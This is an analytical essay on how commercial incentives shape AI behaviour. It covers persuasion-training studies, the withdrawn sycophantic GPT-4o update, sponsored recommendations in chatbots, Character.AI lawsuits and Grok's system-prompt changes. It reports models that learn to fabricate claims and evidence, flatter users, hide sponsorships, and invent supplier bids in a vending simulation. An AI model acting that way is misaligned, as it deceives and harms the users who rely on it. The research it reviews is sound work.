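In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when a language model learns only from an audience's approval. They used two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Both are much smaller than frontier developers' models.

Each model wrote sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronic products, campaign statements from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. The instructions were to write persuasive text but stay faithful to the source.

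For every training item, the model wrote two competing messages, each preceded by reasoning that the audience didn't see. Twenty simulated people read both messages, commented on them and picked one. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played all twenty from short biographies, some of which describe film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. The audience couldn't see the product description, biography or article behind the messages, so it had no way to catch a lie, and *q* was zero by design.

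El and Zou then trained the models in two ways. In *rejection fine-tuning* (RFT), they kept the message that most of the audience preferred, discarded the other, and adjusted the model to make the winner more likely. Training reduces this loss:

*RFT loss = −E[log π(w | a)]*

Here *a* is the source item, *w* is the winning message with its reasoning, *π(w | a)* is the probability that the model gives to writing *w*, and *E* is the average over training items. In *text feedback* (TFB), the model also learns to predict the comments *t₁* to *t₂₀* that the audience made about the two messages *m₁* and *m₂*:

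*TFB loss = RFT loss − λE[log π(t₁ | a, m₁, m₂) + … + log π(t₂₀ | a, m₁, m₂)]*

El and Zou set the weight *λ* to 1. The idea is that a comment such as "I like that it's waterproof" carries more information than a bare vote. Neither formula measures truth, so a false claim helps or hurts only through its effect on the audience.

### What the models gained and what changed

El and Zou then ran each trained model against its untrained version on the test items. They measured gains in percentage points above an even 50% split. Separately, they used GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, to check the messages for five kinds of problem. The last three columns give the share of messages it flagged.

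| Task and problem | Model | Gain in win rate, RFT / TFB | Untrained | After RFT | After TFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | +0.08 / +0.52 | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | +6.26 / +5.93 | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Elections: populism | Qwen | +2.41 / +3.04 | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| | Llama | +4.16 / +4.87 | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | +2.41 / +3.04 | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
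| | Llama | +4.16 / +4.87 | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | +5.44 / +7.51 | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | +2.82 / +2.43 | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Qwen | +5.44 / +7.51 | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| | Llama | +2.82 / +2.43 | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |

Eighteen of the twenty rates rose after training. El and Zou conclude that models become less aligned as they get better at competing, and they call this tradeoff "Moloch's Bargain". The increase is fairly consistent, but the details support a weaker conclusion than the name suggests.

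Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by 57% under RFT, the largest relative increase in that task. In absolute terms, that is about 15 flagged pitches out of 1,024 instead of 9. Qwen's sales barely improved despite the added misrepresentation, gaining only 0.08 points.

On social media, Qwen's disinformation rate almost tripled under TFB, from 1.66% to 4.79%, while Llama's fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, even though Llama also won more approval. El and Zou report an average relative increase in disinformation of 71%, which gives Qwen's large percentage rise from a low base the same weight as Llama's fall from a high one. The average rate across the two models rose from 4.72% to 5.16%, an increase of about 9%.

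The abstract is also misleading, because it pairs gains and harms from different experiments. It reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the first figure is for Llama with RFT and the second is for Llama with TFB. With RFT, Llama's deceptive marketing rose by 5.7%. For elections, the 4.9% gain in votes is for Llama with TFB, while the 22.3% rise in disinformation and the 12.5% rise in populism are for Qwen with RFT, which gained only 2.4 points. The pairing doesn't always exaggerate the harm, since Llama's disinformation rose by 26.2%, more than the abstract's figure, although its populism rose by less, 8.5%. Only the social media figures come from a single model and method, including the 188.6% rise in disinformation, the largest increase of all.

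To detect disinformation, GPT-4o looked for numbers or quantitative claims that were not in the source. This catches a post about a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, that gave the death toll as 80 when the article said at least 78. The test is both broader and narrower than the ordinary meaning of disinformation, because it would also catch a correct number that the model added from outside the source and would miss an invented scandal with no numbers in it. The populism check looked for charged phrases such as "take back", which are not falsehoods.

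El and Zou checked GPT-4o's labels by hand, using ten positive and ten negative examples for each problem. Agreement was good for most problems, but ten negatives are too few to detect a 1% error rate, which would be enough to account for all the misrepresentation found in the pitches Qwen wrote before training.

Flagged messages were also too rare to explain most of the increase in win rate. GPT-4o flagged 2.6% of Llama's pitches after text feedback. Even if each of those pitches had won over the entire audience instead of tying, they would have added only 1.3 points to the win rate, which rose by 5.9 points. Most of the gain must have come from something else, perhaps livelier writing, so a seller in this experiment could probably have discarded every flagged pitch and kept most of the extra sales.

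El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. On average, misrepresentation rose by 18%, populism rose by 19% and election disinformation didn't change, while unsafe encouragement fell by about 6%. The size of the gain doesn't predict the size of the harm, since Qwen now gained 4.0 to 7.8 points in sales, far more than before, while its misrepresentation rose by only 6% to 9%.

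El and Zou didn't train a control model on randomly chosen messages instead of winning ones, so they can't separate the effect of competition from the effect of fine-tuning itself. Fine-tuning a small model on its own writing might make it embellish more, regardless of which messages the audience prefers.

### Real people and simulated buyers

El and Zou tested whether the gains carried over to people by showing 49 pairs of sales pitches to online participants, 38 of whom passed the attention checks. One pitch in each pair came from the untrained Llama and the other from Llama after training with text feedback. Participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. A result this far from 50% would be very unlikely by chance if all 925 choices were independent, but they came from only 38 people.

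This shows that training with simulated customers can teach a model to write pitches that real customers like. It doesn't show that people like false pitches, because at a rate of 2.6%, GPT-4o would flag only one or two of the 49 pitches written after training.

The participants also couldn't return a phone case that turned out not to be silicone, leave a bad review or avoid the seller next time, because they bought nothing. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may know enough to penalise fabrications. The experiment leaves out reputation, so it provides little evidence of how well reputation works. It is a better guide to markets where buyers never learn the truth, and perhaps to markets where AI agents do the shopping, since a sales model trained on simulated buyers would meet much the same kind of buyer there.

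The experiment also can't show how larger models would behave. A more capable model might find it easier to persuade people without misstating facts, or it might be better at finding lies that work. El and Zou did try to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's own service, which rejected the election data as unsafe but accepted the sales and social media tasks. Training with RFT raised the model's sales win rate by 8.1 points with the original audience, but El and Zou give no misrepresentation rates for the model. OpenAI's own rule blocked one profitable use of its product but allowed the sales task, where deception is already illegal under American consumer law.

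### Stronger training and larger models

A few months before El and Zou's paper, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). They had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people and checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 of the models' claims. Additional training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompts up to 27%. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also reduced accuracy. The study tested political persuasion rather than sales, but its participants were real people, so it is much stronger evidence of a trade-off between persuasion and truth than a simulated audience can provide.

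Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, applied stronger training pressure to small models, including the same Qwen3-8B. The model being trained played a prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey and received a fixed list of evidence. A larger model played the juror and estimated the probability that the defendant was guilty after each of three rounds. The prosecutor was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes repeated attempts and each one is scored. Its score was essentially the change in the juror's estimate.

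Qwen3-8B at first raised a sceptical juror's estimate of the probability of guilt, which started at 10%, by 37 points on average. After 100 training steps, it raised the estimate by 86 points. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The increase carried over to tasks the model had not been trained on, such as persuading a buyer to view a house. A 14-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern.

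The juror in this experiment was even more trusting than El and Zou's customers because it was told that the prosecutor's evidence was always true. This made inventing evidence an easy way to win. Still, fabrication mattered more here than in El and Zou's sales task. It was among the tactics associated with the largest shifts in belief, although honest logical argument was also associated with larger shifts.

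Wei and colleagues then tried to make the model persuasive without making it dishonest. Telling it which tactics were forbidden helped at first, but the effect faded as training continued. The model learned to recognise fabrications almost perfectly when taught to, but its behaviour hardly changed. Penalising each forbidden tactic worked better and reduced such tactics by 55% to 57%. But the penalised models became only 26% to 27% more persuasive, whereas Qwen3-8B had become more than twice as persuasive without a penalty. Adding honest examples from a stronger model improved both results. Such a penalty is close to a truthfulness standard built into training, and a company that adopted it would lose some sales to any competitor that didn't.

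Training also made the models worse at recognising a given set of fabrications as false. This resembles the "strategic delusion" Evans and colleagues warned about, in which a system comes to believe what is profitable to say.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) did not reproduce the effect. After 50 steps of reinforcement learning towards business goals, the rate of deception rose by only two percentage points, which was not statistically significant. However, 50 steps may be too few to produce the effect.

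The evidence on the largest models comes from having them run a business, without training them to succeed at it. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied 13 frontier models that managed competing vending machines for a simulated year. Of the 2,583 emails the models sent one another, 12.6% contained false factual claims, manipulation, collusion or threats. About two-thirds of these were false claims. More capable models behaved neither better nor worse than less capable ones.

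Much of this may have been carelessness. Li and colleagues found no stated intention to deceive in the available reasoning behind the false claims, though they saw only summaries of it. The model could have checked all 137 of its false claims about payments against its own bank records. The behavior of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in a vending simulation looks more deliberate. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that it invented bids from suppliers while earning a record average balance of $11,182.

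A sentence about profit in a model's instructions can affect its judgement. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested eight models on ambiguous safety reports from a fictional manufacturer, such as one about a run of workplace accidents that the company's own expert had played down. Each model reviewed the reports with and without an instruction to maximise profitability and to avoid both needless alarms and missed risks. The instruction raised the share of judgements that dismissed the risk by 6.8 percentage points, and cut recommendations to inform the board from 74% to 61%. The effect varied widely between models, and those from Alibaba, Google and Anthropic barely changed.

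Four of the models then received an objective without the warning about needless alarms. The profit objective increased dismissive judgements by 8.3 points, and the growth objective by 9.7. An instruction to serve stakeholders in general increased them by 6.4 points, just short of statistical significance, as did an instruction to pursue profit and safety together. With safety as the only objective, the change was 0.6 points.

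## ChatGPT and Character.AI: flattery, attachment and advertising

Companies can train consumer chatbots on the reactions of real users, much as El and Zou trained their models on the votes of a simulated audience. OpenAI tried this in April 2025 and had to withdraw the updated model within days.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

The update made GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, more *sycophantic*, meaning that it agreed with users or flattered them at the expense of accuracy or users' interests. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

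In the last stage of training, OpenAI uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

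An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal carries 80% of the weight, the candid answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If it carries 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. The flattering answer takes the lead when the main signal's weight falls below two-thirds, so a developer could increase the weight on users' approval in several small steps without seeing any harm, and then see the model's behaviour change.

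None of OpenAI's tests before release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, but that trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which are poor measures of whether a model pleases people too much. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and later said this was "the wrong call".

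OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy, to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good, and to give more weight to expert testers. Its list of changes doesn't include dropping the thumbs data. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky.

Thumbs-up ratings don't measure revenue, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone chose flattery to make money. A charity that trained on the same ratings could have made the same mistake. But a company that needs people to keep using its product has a strong reason to collect such ratings and trust them. The quick withdrawal is good evidence that concern for their reputation restrains companies, though this flattery was blatant enough for users to notice, and milder flattery might have stayed.

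### Advice that people prefer and that makes them worse

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how common such flattery is and how it affects people. They gave 11 models 11,587 prompts, including 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong in all 2,000 posts, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

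The headline finding, that models affirm users 49% more often than humans do, is harder to interpret. It seems to be an average of three figures, one of which has no human comparison. That figure is a 47% endorsement rate for harmful actions such as forging a signature, and it counts only replies that took a clear side. The median model took a clear side in about 1,400 of 6,560 replies, so it explicitly endorsed roughly a tenth of the harmful actions.

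Cheng and colleagues' experiments on people are more informative. They recruited 2,405 Americans for three experiments. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict in which Reddit readers had blamed them, and read a reply that approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table gives the estimated effect of flattering responses compared with critical ones, in points on a seven-point scale.

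| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Rated quality of the reply | Willingness to return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Participant's own conflict, live chat | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. Flattery still influenced participants when its tone was neutral. Participants trusted a reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much. Many described the flattering model as "objective" or "fair".

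The experiments had no neutral condition, partly because readers tended to take neutral replies as approval. The results therefore can't separate the effect of flattery from the effect of criticism. Nobody had judged who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. The researchers measured intentions after a single exchange, not whether anyone made up with a friend or went back to the chatbot.

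Even so, the result counts against the idea that customers will choose the better product, because participants gave higher ratings to the advice that made them less willing to mend a relationship. Myra Cheng, the lead author, worries that people will lose the skills to handle difficult social situations (Stanford University, 2026). Cheng and colleagues think market forces alone are unlikely to fix the problem and suggest that regulators require behavioural audits before release. A ban on advertising wouldn't fix it, because a company funded by subscriptions also profits when users return. Companies that buy AI to write software have more reason to want candour, since mistakes cost them money.

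### Advertising in ChatGPT

Advertising gives a chatbot company a second customer, the advertiser, whose interests may differ from the user's. Altman once called advertising a "last resort", according to Storyboard18. PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay* reports that OpenAI postponed its advertising plans in December 2025 to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. By 9 February 2026, some American users were seeing ads on the free tier and on Go, the cheapest subscription, according to Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT*.

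OpenAI had published its rules three weeks earlier, in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). The company promises to label ads, keep them separate from answers and not let them influence those answers. It also promises not to sell conversations to advertisers or optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. During the test, it would show no ads to users it believed to be under 18 and none near topics such as health or politics.

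ChatGPT's advertising business grew quickly. By 31 August, it was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October, OpenAI introduced a visual format and more tools for advertisers to measure results, as described in *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported more than 100,000 advertisers and 89 countries. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reported 83 countries, and 20,000 advertisers in late August.

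OpenAI said in March that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few users dismissed them. This is encouraging, but the company chose the measures, and users can't report a bias they haven't noticed. *OpenAI’s New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, asks how users could trust a model's answers if a company trained it to earn advertising revenue. OpenAI says it doesn't do this, and nobody has shown otherwise, but an outsider would find it hard to check.

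Zoë Hitzig, an economist who resigned from OpenAI as the test began, made a more careful objection in the *New York Times*. Hitzig did not consider advertising immoral and expected the first ads to follow the company's principles. But Hitzig worried about later versions, because a growing advertising business would give OpenAI ever stronger reasons to override its own rules, and because people have told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs, thinking it had no hidden agenda.

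The separation of ads from answers may be the easiest rule to erode. Reuters Institute's *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots* describes a range of advertising, with OpenAI's labelled boxes at the obvious end and commercial content inside the answer itself at the other. Putting ads inside answers need not make a chatbot noticeably worse. When researchers instructed models to do this in *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), scores on some standard tests fell by only about 2%, so a company that watched only such scores would see almost no harm.

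Some rivals treated the absence of ads as a selling point. In February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep its chatbot, Claude, free of ads, and bought Super Bowl commercials to publicize the promise. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in January that Google had no plans for ads in its Gemini app. These positions give users who dislike ads an alternative, as competition is meant to do, but the companies can easily reverse them. Anthropic said only that it would explain its reasons if it changed its mind, and Hassabis did not commit Google to keeping Gemini free of ads.

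### What models do when told to favour a sponsor

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested what could happen if a company let sponsors influence a chatbot's answers. They had 23 models act as a flight-booking assistant, with instructions hidden from the user that suggested, but did not require, favouring certain airlines. When a user asked for a flight, the model could recommend a sponsored one or a comparable one at about half the price.

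Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. On average, they did so for 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. In a second test, the user had already chosen a cheaper airline and only wanted to book it, but every model brought up the sponsored flight at least sometimes. In a third, a user in financial trouble asked for advice, and the model's instructions encouraged it to promote payday lenders, which offer very expensive short-term loans, when this was necessary for the user's benefit.

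| Model | Recommended the expensive flight | Hid the sponsorship when raising a sponsored flight | Promoted a payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% | at least 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% | at least 60% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% | 0–1% |

Claude 4.5 Opus almost never promoted the lender, which shows that models don't have to follow such instructions, but it was also the worst of the four at telling users about a sponsorship. The models misled users mostly by what they recommended and what they left out. Wu and colleagues found no false claims about the flights' prices, durations or stops, so a standard against negligent falsehoods, of the kind Evans and colleagues propose, would have caught very little of this behavior.

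OpenAI places ChatGPT's current ads outside the answer, so these results don't describe them, but they do suggest that keeping ads out of the answer matters a great deal. Telling models to put the customer first helped in many cases, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even when told to serve only the customer. Newer models may behave differently.

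*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests on 12 models, mostly small ones with openly available weights, and found the same main pattern. The ten open models recommended the sponsored flight in 47% of trials, and two older OpenAI models did so in 53%. However, the measured rate depends on which AI judge scores the replies. Three judges scoring the same replies from the open models put the rate at 47%, 65% and 71%.

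Maier and colleagues also tested a short request that users could add themselves, asking the model to list every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell to 1% for the open models and to zero for the OpenAI models. By comparison, an instruction from the booking site to serve only the customer reduced GPT-4o's rate from 45% to 26%. The request is easy to add, but it works partly because the user tells the model what to choose. A traveller who cares about more than price would need a different request, and a user who doesn't suspect a bias has no reason to add one.

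Payday lenders are a harder case. The open models promoted them in 958 of 1,000 trials and the OpenAI models in all 200. These counts include any reply that named a lender or a payday loan, but a check of 30 replies suggested that few were warnings. Maier and colleagues argue that only safety training, not a comparison table, can protect someone in financial distress. This is plausible, but they tested the table only on flights, so nobody yet knows whether a similar request would help a borrower.

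### Ads, quality and price

OpenAI defends advertising as a way to fund access for people who won't or can't pay. Altman replied to Anthropic's commercials, which he called dishonest, by arguing that Anthropic sells an expensive product to rich people while OpenAI wants to reach billions who can't afford a subscription. The argument has some force. Half of the American users surveyed by Brynjolfsson and colleagues would give up all AI tools for a month for about $11, so many of them would presumably not pay $20 a month for one.

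In *Monetizing Intelligence*, Ji, Xu and Feng (2026) work out when this defence holds. In their model, one platform serves users who differ in how much they value better answers. The platform can't observe this value, *θ*, which lies between 0 and 1 for each user. It offers a menu of plans, each with a quality *q*, an advertising intensity *α* between 0 and 1, and a price *T*. Ads lower the quality users experience, but better service makes each ad more valuable to the platform.

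Without ads, the platform may turn away people who would gladly pay something. A good cheap plan tempts premium subscribers to switch to it, so the platform would have to cut the premium price to keep them. Ji and colleagues measure what a user is worth after this loss with the *virtual value*:

*v(θ) = θ − (1 − F(θ)) / f(θ)*

Here *F(θ)* is the share of users with values below *θ*, and *f(θ)* is the density of users at *θ*. If users are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expression becomes *2θ − 1*, which is negative for users with values below one half. A platform that sold only subscriptions would then offer those users nothing useful. Advertising revenue can make some of them worth serving.

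This leaves other users worse off, including people who never see an ad. Suppose a premium plan is worth $30 a month to a heavy user, who could instead take a middle plan and come out $7 ahead. The platform can charge at most $23 for premium. If ads make the middle plan worse, so that the user would come out only $5 ahead, the platform can charge $25 for the same premium service. In the model, some users of fully ad-supported plans gain, while those on partly ad-supported and ad-free plans lose.

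A moderate legal limit on advertising can therefore be better for consumers as a whole than no limit or a ban. It makes the cheaper plans more useful, which forces the platform to offer premium users a better deal, and leaves enough revenue to pay for the service. Ji and colleagues show this is possible under some conditions, but they don't estimate where the limit should be for a real chatbot.

The model assumes a monopoly, but annoyed ChatGPT subscribers can move to rivals. The model also assumes that users know how much the ads degrade each plan when they choose one. The AI models that Wu and colleagues tested often hid the sponsorship, and users who don't see the bias will overrate the ad-supported plan, so they could benefit less than the model implies.

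Advertising doesn't yet pay for much either. In August, ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, so ad revenue of $1 billion a year came to less than a dollar per user. Many lived in countries without ads, and the figure has probably risen since. But to fund free access through ads alone, OpenAI will need to earn far more from each user, and Hitzig expected that pressure to wear down the rules.

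### Character.AI and the courts

Character.AI, founded in 2021 by two former Google engineers, sold attachment more directly by letting users talk to invented characters that can play friends, therapists or lovers. In February 2024, a 14-year-old in Florida, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself after months of conversations with one of these characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, alleging that it had designed its product to make children dependent and had failed to protect them. Other families brought similar claims.

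In May 2025, a federal judge allowed most of Garcia's case to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with several families in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the product caused the deaths.

Character.AI added warnings and a separate model for teenagers after the first lawsuits. In November 2025 it stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters, citing news reports and questions from regulators. Lawsuits may also have influenced OpenAI, which introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after parents sued it over their teenage son's death.

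So courts can make companies correct harm, but here they were slow. Character.AI's ban came 21 months after Setzer's death and 13 months after his mother's lawsuit, whereas OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days. This is probably largely because ChatGPT's problem was easier to see. Any user could post an absurd compliment online, but almost no one else could see a teenager's private conversations with a companion chatbot. The users most at risk were also the least likely to leave, perhaps because they valued those conversations highly.

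In August 2024, two months before Garcia sued, Google hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology in a deal that the *Wall Street Journal* put at $2.7 billion, and early investors cashed out. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval, as the company reported in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The price was about 3% of the company's earlier billion-dollar valuation.

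The lawsuits may not have caused the bankruptcy, since the company had also lost its founders and faced much larger competitors. But the bankruptcy is an example of Shavell's problem of the firm that can't pay. Anyone harmed by Character.AI who had not already settled must now compete with its other creditors for what is left, and people with injury claims usually rank behind secured lenders. One way around this is to sue a richer company that contributed to the product, as Google's part in the earlier settlement shows.

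Forty-two state attorneys general objected to Character.AI selling its users' conversations along with its other assets, TechSpot reported in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). The company now says it will not transfer the accounts and data of under-18s. The service will keep running for adults, and their data will go to the new owner.

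## Grok: a company that makes truth-seeking its mission

OpenAI promises that advertisers will not influence ChatGPT's answers. Elon Musk makes a larger promise about Grok, the chatbot of his AI company xAI. He says that Grok is meant to seek the truth above all, and that an AI that does so is also the safest kind.

### From curiosity to care

When Musk launched xAI in July 2023, he said the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking", as Fortune (2023) reported. In a transcript of the talk on Readwise, he describes truth-seeking as minimising the error between what the AI thinks is true and what is true. He expects such an AI to want to understand the universe and to be "pro-humanity", because it would find a universe with humans more interesting than one without them, much as Earth is more interesting than Mars.

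Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) quotes Musk's reasons for preferring truth-seeking to programming morality into an AI. Somebody would have to decide whose morality to use, and Musk fears that a system taught what is good also learns the opposite and could flip to it.

However, an AI could be interested in people without caring about them. Astral Codex Ten points out that scientists' curiosity about fruit flies does little to benefit the flies. A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group, or learn what it could from people and then move on. Musk's plan would also still require someone to choose the AI's values. Random noise is more complex than a city by some mathematical measures, so someone would have to make sure the AI preferred the city.

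Astral Codex Ten also doubts that anyone could build such an AI on purpose. Developers reward behaviour, and many different goals produce the same behaviour during training. An AI that seemed curious might really want to know the position of every atom in the solar system, which would be easiest if there were no atoms left. Every developer has this problem, but an AI that follows orders is easier to correct, because its owner can tell it to be curious and later tell it to stop. (This leaves the owner in command, which is a danger of its own.)

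The case for truthfulness is stronger than the case for curiosity. People can oversee an AI more easily if it doesn't deceive them. According to the anonymous Muskwiki's summary of a 2024 interview, Musk also said that training an AI to tell small lies could lead it to catastrophic conclusions. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley and colleagues, 2025) gives this some support. When the researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, it also gave malicious answers on unrelated subjects, including that AI should enslave humans.

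But truthfulness removes only some of the dangers. New Mexico has sued Musk, xAI, X and SpaceX, alleging that Grok made sexual images of real children in the state and that the defendants ignored warnings from staff, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026). A court has yet to rule on the claims. A chatbot that never stated a falsehood could still make such images, because the person asking for them knows they are fake.

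### What xAI told Grok to say

A *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that a company gives a chatbot before the user's message. In February 2025, somebody at xAI used Grok's system prompt to tell it to ignore sources that accused Musk or President Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed the instruction.

That May, Musk appeared with Trump and Saudi royalty and repeated that xAI's goal was a "maximally truth seeking AI" (PolitiQuote, *The goal with XAI is to have a maximally truth seeking AI*). On 14 May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X, Musk's social network. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI blamed an unauthorised change that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*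 reports that the change bypassed the company's review process. xAI didn't name the person who made it, but promised stricter review, a team to monitor Grok around the clock, and publication of the system prompts on GitHub. Grok also questioned the death toll of the Holocaust that month, and The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not said whether the same change was the cause.

The July episode is harder to blame on a rogue employee. According to PolitiFact, xAI itself told Grok over the 4 July weekend to assume that media viewpoints are biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) describes an answer in which Grok called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. Within days, Grok published antisemitic posts that invoked Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed old code that, for 16 hours, had made Grok echo extremist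 posts by X users.

Media bias exists, so there is some reason to tell a model to be wary of the media. But under this instruction the model was to distrust certain sources from the start, whereas a truth-seeker would check each claim.

Reporters could see the new instructions because xAI had published its prompts, but the published record was incomplete. xAI blamed the antisemitic posts partly on an instruction not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", which the software developer Simon Willison did not find in the history of the published prompts. Willison thought updating the published prompts by hand was inadequate and recommended publishing them automatically. xAI still keeps a public page of prompts for the Grok assistant and its bot on X, but outsiders have to trust that these are the prompts in use.

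Also in July 2025, the Associated Press reported that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering contested questions, such as those about Israel and the Palestinians. Its published instructions did not call for this. xAI said that because the model could identify its maker, it looked up what the company or Musk had said in order to match their views. The company then instructed Grok not to rely on outside sources about its own preferences. If xAI's explanation is right, this is more worrying than a rogue employee, because a chatbot can defer to its owner without anyone instructing it to.

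None of this looks like an attempt to make money. Posts in praise of Hitler drive away advertisers and customers, and a company that cared only about revenue would have been more careful. Musk's stated mission was to put truth first, but he still decided what counted as bias.

### What the tests measure

Musk has found it difficult to move Grok's politics. The *New York Times* put questions from an ideology survey to successive versions of Grok. By 11 July 2025, updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions and to the left on about a third (FlowingData, 2025). In another 2025 study, more than 10,000 Americans judged the political slant of 24 models' answers to 30 questions, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. They rated Grok the most left-wing, one of the researchers writes in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*. Yet when the think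 tank Brookings tested seven chatbots, only Grok had changed much as power shifted in Washington. These results are compatible if Grok started on the left, as most models do, and then moved.

In June 2026, the *Washington Post* asked models political questions, limited each answer to 30 words, and had a reporter sort the answers by the arguments they contained. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) describes the method. The shares below come from Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*, and the model versions come from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

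| Model | Only left-leaning arguments | Only right-leaning arguments | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% |

Mediaite counts Grok among the most balanced models, but 73% of Grok's answers gave only one side, compared with 43% of Claude's. Grok's one-sided answers were split between left and right, with slightly more on the left. If there were 30 questions, as the percentages suggest, the split was 12 to 10. The Decoder thinks someone at xAI intervened on trans rights, where Grok gave only right-leaning arguments that matched Musk's position. That is possible, but one match among 30 questions is weak evidence.

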